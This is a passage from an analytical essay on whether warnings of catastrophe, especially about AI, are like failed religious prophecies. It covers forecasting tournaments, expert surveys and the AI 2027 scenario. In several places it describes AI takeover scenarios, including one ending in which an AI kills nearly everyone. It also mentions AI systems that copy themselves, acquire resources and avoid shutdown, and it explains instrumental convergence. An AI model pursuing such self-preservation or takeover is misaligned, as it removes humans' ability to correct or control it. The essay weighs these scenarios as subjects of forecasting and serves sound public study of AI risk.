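By this move, as Melton saw, believers swap a prediction that events could refute for one that nothing could. (The disciple then undid his own work by predicting that the child would return in 1820.)

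Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the milder claim is also wrong, partly because of survivorship bias. If 100 groups each predicted the end of the world and 80 broke up within a year, a historian decades later might still find 18 of the 20 survivors, because they have offices and newsletters, but only four of the 80 that broke up. She would conclude that 82% of groups survive (18 of 22), when the true figure is 20%. Kelly found that even among the published cases, the most common outcome was the end of the group.

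He also re-examined the cases in the two most influential reviews. Of Melton's five examples of surviving groups, two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Lorne Dawson's 1999 review counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his source said it no longer existed. Both reviews also counted Martin's group as a survivor.

Whether a group survives a failed prophecy seems to depend on where the prophecy came from. Kelly found that groups that drew their dates from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than groups that relied on a leader's private revelations. A plausible reason is that people who calculate a date from the Bible can blame their calculation and still trust the Bible, whereas a prophet's followers can only blame the prophet. Jehovah's Witnesses have changed their chronology several times,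 and Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that they don't understand prophecy as a prediction that can fail.

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting seemed narrow, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the flood failed to come. Kelly addresses this objection in his article, arguing that by Festinger's own standard only belief in the specific prophecy counts. Both are right about what happened. The three gave up the date and kept the larger belief that had produced it, which is probably the most common response among intelligent believers. Whether that response is reasonable depends on whether the larger belief has any support apart from the failed date.

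Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, defend dissonance theory, which they say thousands of later experiments have tested. In one, from 1975, Christians read an article that said Jesus was not the son of God, and those who believed the article was genuine became more convinced of his divinity. They add that Festinger never predicted that belief would always intensify or stay intense forever; he set out five conditions for it to intensify. That is a fair reading of the theory, but the conditions also make the prediction easy to defend after a failure, because one of them may turn out to have been missing.

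The theory of dissonance therefore doesn't depend on Martin's group, but the popular belief that movements double down after a failed prophecy does. Although people sometimes hold a belief more firmly after meeting evidence against it, there is little reason to expect this of a whole movement whose predicted date has passed. A critic who says "of course they doubled down, they always do" is relying on the case of Martin's group, which did not double down.

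### When the doubters leave first

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, offered a different explanation for the fervour that Festinger reported. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that, similarly, a group's most sceptical members leave first after a failed prophecy, so those who remain are on average more fanatical, although none of them has changed their mind.

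When doubters leave a group after a failed prophecy, the group's average confidence can rise even if nobody changes their mind. In a group of ten where four members are 50% sure of the prophecy, four are 80% sure and two are 99% sure, the average is about 72%. If the four least confident members leave, the average among the other six is about 86%. Yudkowsky thought the remaining members might then become more confident themselves, because they encourage each other and no longer hear moderate voices. He concluded that groups should be slow to expel people who disagree.

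Yudkowsky's first example of evaporative cooling was Martin's group, in which a member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. Several others left before the last deadline, so the doubters seem to have gone first. But the fervent remnant that evaporative cooling was meant to explain soon gave up the prophecy as well. Yudkowsky also mentioned Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruiting suffered after failed predictions, and two cases that he knew by report or from experience. One was the split among Ayn Rand's admirers after her affair with a younger colleague came to light, and the other was an email list that most of the libertarians left after a barrage of insults. These cases are anecdotes, and although evaporative cooling probably happens in some groups, nobody has shown how often. A group that loses its doubters may also go on to lose everyone else.

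The idea is still a useful warning to outside observers of a movement. If a forecast about AI fails and the movement looks more extreme a year later, an observer would need to have followed the same people through that year to know whether any of them had become more extreme.

### Five warnings without prophets

The record of secular warnings is a fairer comparison for most people who warn about technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes a century of these warnings and concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply. It is a polemic, and it treats cases with quite different outcomes as one long run of false alarms.

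In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that bombing would do more of the damage than any other force. British planners later expected an air attack to kill about 600,000 people in 60 days, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. By Palladium's estimate, the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century, and new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Air forces did burn cities on purpose, as Baldwin predicted, but European civilisation survived. Others at the time had feared new weapons in general without naming any, and the atomic bomb was built within 13 years of Baldwin's speech.

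The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s in spite of any crash programme to save them. Famines killed a few million people in that decade. The world's population has since more than doubled, and food per person has risen. The warning does not explain why the prediction failed, because the new varieties of wheat and rice that did most to feed Asia were already spreading when the book came out. Ehrlich had also said it was too late for any remedy to prevent the famines, so he would have been wrong even if the warning had helped.

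Nuclear winter is a different case because the prediction was about what would follow a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Palladium cites two indirect tests as evidence against it. Smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells did not rise into the upper atmosphere in 1991 as some scientists had feared, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 did rise that high but cleared faster than the models predicted. But the Canadian smoke also climbed for weeks as sunlight heated it, which is one of the steps the theory requires. Scientists remain divided, and it makes no sense to call the prediction a failure when nobody has had the chance to observe the outcome.

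The warning about the ozone layer was correct. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, which was worse than anyone had expected from the models. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now slowly recovering, with the Antarctic hole likely to close in the 2060s. Scientists measured both the damage and the recovery, so the case that action averted harm doesn't depend on the mere absence of a disaster. Palladium mentions the replacement of these gases in half a sentence, as one of several examples of industry solving a problem.

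Y2K is the hardest case to judge. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared they would mistake 2000 for 1900. Predictions ranged from wrong bills to the collapse of banking and electricity. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and little went wrong. The bug was real, since some faults slipped through. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, for example, gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But Italy and South Korea, which had prepared much less than Britain or the United States, had hardly more trouble. They may have depended less on old software or benefited from programs that others had already fixed, or much of the money may have been wasted. The repairs most likely averted many expensive failures, but civilisation was probably never close to collapse.

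### "They have always been wrong"

None of the five disasters happened as the most alarmed forecasters described. But only Baldwin's and Ehrlich's forecasts clearly failed on their own terms, and a critic who argues from this record needs mistaken forecasts, because a disaster may fail to happen for other reasons. Even if the critic found eight groundless alarms, how much could we infer from them about a ninth?

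The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of question in the 18th century. If an event has happened k times in n trials, and we knew nothing about its frequency beforehand, the chance that it happens next time is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight alarms with no disaster, the estimated chance of disaster at the next alarm is 1/(8 + 2), or 10%. This estimate treats every possible rate p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. If the rate is p, the probability of eight alarms with no disaster is (1 − p)⁸, which is small when p is high, so high rates become implausible. The average rate, weighted by this probability, is the integral of p(1 − p)⁸ divided by the integral of (1 − p)⁸, which is 1/90 divided by 1/9, or 10%.

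A 10% chance of extinction would be an appalling risk, and under the decision rule a far smaller chance would justify considerable expense. It would take 98 false alarms to bring the estimate down to 1%, so a run of eight is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

An advocate would be wrong, though, to quote the 10% as an estimate of the danger. Nearly all of it comes from assuming that every rate was equally likely to begin with, which hardly anyone believes about the end of the world. Under Laplace's rule, someone who starts out thinking that about one alarm in 1,000 comes true is like a person who has already seen 998 quiet alarms, and eight more lower her estimate only to one in 1,008. So neither an open-minded person nor a sceptic learns much from the record, which leaves the first worried and the second still sceptical.

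Predictions of extinction raise a further difficulty, because nobody would survive to record that one was correct. Suppose each alarm carries a 20% chance of extinction on 1,000 planets and a 0.1% chance on another 1,000. After eight alarms, people are still alive on about 168 of the dangerous planets and 992 of the safer ones. On all of them, a historian can correctly write that predictions of extinction have always been wrong. Philosophers disagree about what she should infer from this. Some say she can infer nothing about the risk, because any surviving historian would find the same record. Others say she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the surviving historians, in which case she is probably on a safer planet (992 chances in 1,160, or 86%).

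This excuse applies only to disasters that would have left no observers, which is a narrower set than people who use it sometimes suppose. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, historians would still have been around to record that Ehrlich was right. The same goes for Baldwin's war and for a collapse of the banks in January 2000. When predicted disasters of this kind don't occur, that is real evidence about how well alarmed people judge danger, and most of the cases on the usual lists are of this kind.

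The usual lists have other biases. If governments act on the best-supported warnings, as they did on ozone, those dangers shrink and the warnings can look foolish afterwards, while weak warnings fail without any intervention. Warnings that come true also tend to drop off the list, because people remember them as history. Epidemiologists said for years that a new respiratory virus could spread around the world and kill millions, and in 2020 one did. The pandemic was not an existential catastrophe, but neither were the disasters Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s.

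The critic also had to decide what to count, and this choice of reference class matters more than the arithmetic. Laplace's rule gives very different answers for different classes:

| Reference class | Count | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| Famous alarms about technology | 0 in 8 | 10% |
| New technologies that somebody called a threat to civilisation | 0 in 200 | 0.5% |
| Human species that died out after ours spread | 3 in 3 | 80% |

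The counts are only illustrative. The last row is a version of an argument made by people who fear AI, that a species fares badly when something cleverer turns up. Scientists dispute how far our ancestors were to blame for the other three. A person can get almost any number by choosing the class, and a person with a motive can easily find a class that suits it. Someone can defend a particular class only by arguing that its members resemble the new danger in the ways that matter. That requires looking at how the new danger is supposed to work, which the appeal to the record was meant to make unnecessary. Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge apart from the trend.

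### A forecast with a date on it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known dated forecast about AI. The scenario describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research, improve themselves and become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, developers slow down and things go fairly well. In the other, they keep racing and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

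Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still see a 50% chance that the event comes after 2029. The note was accurate, but the title had given the public the earlier and more striking date, an example of the selective emphasis that Schneider described.

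The AI Futures Project then revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because new models were improving faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly.

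The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

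These revisions don't look much like the behaviour of a sect. The leader of the Baha'i splinter group mentioned above set 20 dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995, replacing each one after it passed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their dates before any of them had passed, sometimes to a later year, and gave measurable reasons.

The November revision still has weaknesses. It relies more on METR's report than on any other single source, and METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 times by that month, and they could not say with confidence why it had been wrong. They wrote that they were publishing quickly because the topic was so urgent. They acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that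 any would undermine the main conclusions. If they are right about 2027, a month of checking would have lost valuable time. But believing that time is short can also lead people to accept weaker evidence for that belief.

The scenario's authors graded its statements about 2025 and published a partly unfavourable result. Those statements could therefore plainly be proved wrong, although critics often say that nothing could disprove such forecasts because the predicted date keeps moving. Others have made predictions with even shorter deadlines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months.

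The charge has more force against some of the milestones. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would prefer. In December 2027, one person could say that a laboratory had reached the milestone while another said it was still far off. A milestone that only insiders can perceive is uncomfortably similar to the Universal Link's cosmic energy. The remedy is to agree in advance on something visible, such as how many human researchers the leading companies still employ. The exception for a deliberate slowdown is sensible, but somebody should also say beforehand how much slowing would count.

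The final step, from very capable AI to human extinction, is the least testable. Years without a disaster do not refute the claim that some future system would kill everyone, and if the claim is true, nobody will be left to confirm it. The opposite claim, that advanced AI will never escape human control, has the same problem. Each new system that stays under control is consistent with it, and the first decisive evidence against it might be the disaster. People on either side can make their position easier to test by naming smaller events they expect to see first.

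Some critics find the forecasters' calm harder to believe than their dates. The day after the November revision, Wennerberg wrote in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) that if he expected even a 10% chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind with fear and would not be making charts about it. He assumes the forecasters are sincere and does not try to judge whether they are right. People can stay calm about a danger and still be right about it, as surgeons often do.

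Wennerberg quotes a specific, near-term prediction by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives normally, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. If life is still normal in November 2027, critics will say he was wrong, although he thought that outcome four times as likely as the catastrophe. He gave a normal year a probability of 80%, and a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% would give it 99.9%, so a normal year would favour the sceptic by only about 1.25 to 1. Five such predictions, each followed by a normal year, would favour the sceptic by about three to one. A single catastrophe would favour Shlegeris by 200 to one.

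## Are the most worried forecasters less accurate?

Testing whether worried people forecast badly takes many forecasters and many questions, including some that are settled within a few years, so one prediction like Shlegeris's isn't enough. If urgency clouds judgment generally, the most worried forecasters should do worse on those nearer questions too. Researchers could check this with data from a 2022 tournament. By 2025 they could score the first answers, and the worried forecasters were not clearly more or less accurate than the rest.

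### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to two years. The rest were experts on existential risk in general or on specific subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

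The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a summary by the organisers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up study and provides the separate figures for AI. “Catastrophe” meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
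|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, though, the ratios between their estimates were nearly the same. The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). Similarly, individuals who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

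That fits poorly with the idea that people exaggerate the danger they have taken up as a cause. Someone with a career in AI safety has no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war, and might even prefer to play it down, since the two causes compete for money. A general outlook, such as a gloomy temperament or a belief that civilisation is fragile, is a better explanation. So is a habit of rarely giving probabilities below 1%, which would make a person look worried about everything.

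Forecasters' familiarity with probabilities may greatly affect their estimates. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandfold effect would far exceed the gap between the two groups.

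The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup and 51% dropped out, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters. Their median forecast therefore partly reflects who joins the field and who was willing to spend a summer debating existential risk.

### Few people changed their minds

The tournament's organisers had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill, and the two groups would converge. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that the groups did not converge. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

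In comments on the announcement, several participants later suggested why the disagreement had persisted. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another said that a thread of written comments had never changed his beliefs, and that he had wished throughout for a call. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. These are only a handful of recollections, but they suggest that motivated reasoning was not the only reason people continued to disagree.

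The tournament also measured "intersubjective accuracy", which is how well a person predicts other participants' forecasts. These predictions can be checked without waiting until 2100. The organisers wanted to find out whether people who are good at this also make reliable long-range forecasts. Participants with high intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk.

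This could mean that the best-informed people were the least worried, but it could also happen if no one were well informed. Suppose seven members of a group put a risk at 1% and three put it at 10%, and everyone assumes that the others think as they do. The seven correctly guess that the group's median is 1%, while the three wrongly guess 10%. The less worried people score higher only because there are more of them.

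### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports forecasters' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

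Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
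| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This table gives modest evidence for the experts' view of AI. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour, but this assumes the questions were independent. All four depended mainly on how quickly language models would improve, so they amount to little more than one question, and the evidence is closer to three to one.

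The experts' greater faith in technology did not always make them more accurate. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the questions on AI and on climate, but both groups seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology.

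The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their scores on the settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results don't support the claim that worried people are bad forecasters or the claim that good forecasters are worried.

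The test was also weak. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. Scores on such questions are a poor measure of skill. Suppose skilled forecasters gave lower estimates of risk, with a correlation of 0.3, but skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlation between risk estimates and scores would then be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from zero with 169 people. The test could easily have missed a modest link between worry and accuracy, in either direction.

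The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. This is useful in practice because people mostly hear about existential risk from individuals, often those with the most striking numbers.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for at least a million years.

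The participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Range among sceptics | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
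| Range among the concerned | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly cited a point about the evidence, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

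The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would probably shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

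There is a mathematical reason why the expected change is so small. People who expect to change their minds in a particular direction should do so now, so the possible rises and falls in their estimates must balance once weighted by probability. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good crux for someone whose estimate is 25%. There is a 20% chance of an answer that would lower the estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%, which still averages 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). The large drop is unlikely, so the expected movement is small. The two sides also cared about different questions. The concerned wanted to know about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or a real system seeking power.

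The two sides disagreed much less than the headline numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. They disagreed far more about timing. The concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

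### What the stalemate says about bias

Participants could summarise the other side's case well, but they still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. This is poorly explained by a simple bias in which worried people have never met a good objection or sceptics have never understood the argument.

The study gives some reason to doubt that the concerned group was motivated to keep its estimates high. GPT-4 had just been released, which would have given members an excuse to raise their estimates, but none did, and three lowered theirs because of the political response. The sceptics were not avoiding an unwelcome thought either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no difference in policy between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. That position is reasonable under the decision rule set out earlier, since either probability would justify a great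 deal of expense.

But motivated reasoning would also make the gap persist. Rosenberg and colleagues raised this possibility, citing Kunda. They found that the two sides started from different views of the world. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned forecasters started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and thought such arguments deserved weight. Neither starting point is irrational, but a person could adopt either one because it supports the conclusion they want.

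For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers thought this was most likely because people would see it as a sign of new evidence if someone they trust changed their mind. Another reason may be that people like to agree with their friends. The study could not separate the two explanations.

Both groups had motives for their views, though these weren't evenly matched. Many in the concerned group worked in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them. Superforecasters had built their reputations on methods that favour past frequencies over dramatic theories, so an AI catastrophe would reflect badly on those methods. Personality may have mattered too. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics answered emails more fully and met more deadlines, and some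 early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody tested either idea. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it couldn't have measured how much any of these influences contributed.

Its definition of catastrophe also excluded a world in which AI takes permanent control but leaves several billion people alive, although that would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. One commenter on the institute's summary put the chance of extinction at perhaps a fifth of the chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be about whether an AI that had taken over would kill everyone.

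### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers show whether concern is confined to a small movement, though they don't measure anyone's accuracy. The largest, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in 2024. The 1,321 respondents who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures.

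Audiences at events on the subject can give quite different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a discussion at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. They chose from ranges and answered more than two years later, but the main difference was probably that they had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk.

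Researchers choose whether to answer surveys, too. About 15% of those Grace and colleagues contacted for the AI Impacts survey responded. If 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction, and 20% of them reply but only 8% of the others do, a survey gets 60 worried replies and 56 unworried ones. A view held by 30% of researchers then looks like the majority view. If researchers who thought the subject silly were more likely to reply, the survey would understate worry instead. The AI Impacts survey also asked about many other topics, which should have reduced this bias but not eliminated it.

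Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined what experts know. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for a major machine-learning conference, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship he belonged to. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Some respondents must therefore hold both opinions, which are compatible.

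The least concerned respondents knew the least about the arguments for worry, although the most concerned knew slightly less about some practical methods of machine learning. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea, central to those arguments, that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival.

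Field inferred that better communication of these concepts should come first. This assumes that ignorance causes the lack of concern, but people may also decline to study a danger because they find it implausible, just as few people who dismiss astrology have learned its basic terms. His data can't distinguish between these explanations, and at most about ten of his respondents were safety researchers. The data are still evidence against the claim that sceptical experts have generally considered the case for danger and rejected it.

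### Progress since 2025

The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

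Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The score was 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result had been about 2054.

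People who had warned that AI was advancing quickly were mostly right, and some of the people critics accused of exaggerating had been too cautious. Todd notes that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, estimated a somewhat lower pace.

Todd had argued publicly that very capable AI might come soon, so he had a stake in the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* judged a different set of forecasts less harshly. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on two other tests and nearly right on a third, but were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd also noted that he and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on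 employment or economic growth by now. So forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more consistently than its economic effects.

Superforecasters have responded to the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did between mid-2025 and spring 2026. On two questions about speed, superforecasters now give earlier dates than experts: 2047 rather than 2050 for AI that beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work, and 2028 rather than 2030 for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks.

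The panel's experts are less worried than the tournament's were. Their median chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 5% in mid-2026, compared with 12% among AI experts in 2022. AI advanced faster than almost anyone expected between those dates, so the estimate most likely fell because the Forecasting Research Institute asked different experts. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's experts put the chance at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. For a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, superforecasters gave a 70% chance and experts 62%, so superforecasters are not averse to high estimates in general.

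AI systems now make forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a median forecast from four leading models of a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test. Models have no careers to protect, but they were trained on human writing, including a great deal by worried people, so their estimates are not independent of those people's. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes the open problem as finding out how quickly models' forecasting skill declines on questions unlike those in the tests, and questions about extinction are extremely unlike them.

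### From fast progress to extinction

Correctly predicting fast AI progress lends some support to a forecaster's view on extinction, but does not show that the view is right. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, from 0.38% to above 1.5%, when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. That is still only about half of the 3% that experts estimated without that assumption. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expect AI to take until 2450 to become the dominant force. If it happens sooner, some of the trouble they foresee over a thousand years would come this century, so the record since 2022 should make them more worried than they were.

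It doesn't bring the sceptics all the way to the concerned group's view. The sceptics put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned put it at 88%. If AI can cause an existential catastrophe only once powerful AI arrives, dividing each side's final estimate by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe after that point: about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 / 0.90) and 23% for the concerned (20 / 0.88). The ratio between them is still about 170 to one. Apart from timing, the two sides disagree about whether such systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, whether they could kill everyone, and whether society would respond in time. A score on a mathematics test has almost no bearing on these questions.

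No one has scored an estimate of extinction for accuracy, and even humanity's survival to 2100 would barely help to show which forecasters were more accurate. If one forecaster gives extinction by then a 1% chance and another gives it 6%, they give survival 99% and 94%. Survival would therefore favour the first forecaster over the second by only about 1.05 to one.

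## What does a motive prove about a warning?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction, so people often judge the forecasters by what they stand to gain. Much of the public argument about AI in the autumn of 2026 was about motives. Critics said that people who warned of extinction were advertising a product, shaping laws to suit their employers or pleasing their friends, and the people who warned made similar accusations in return. Most of the alleged motives could lead someone either to exaggerate the risk or to play it down.

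| What a person may want | Why they might warn | Why they might dismiss the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Donors fund work on the danger, and a product that could end the world sounds powerful | Investors lose money if governments restrict AI |
| A career | A safety researcher needs a danger to study | An engineer needs the work to go ahead |
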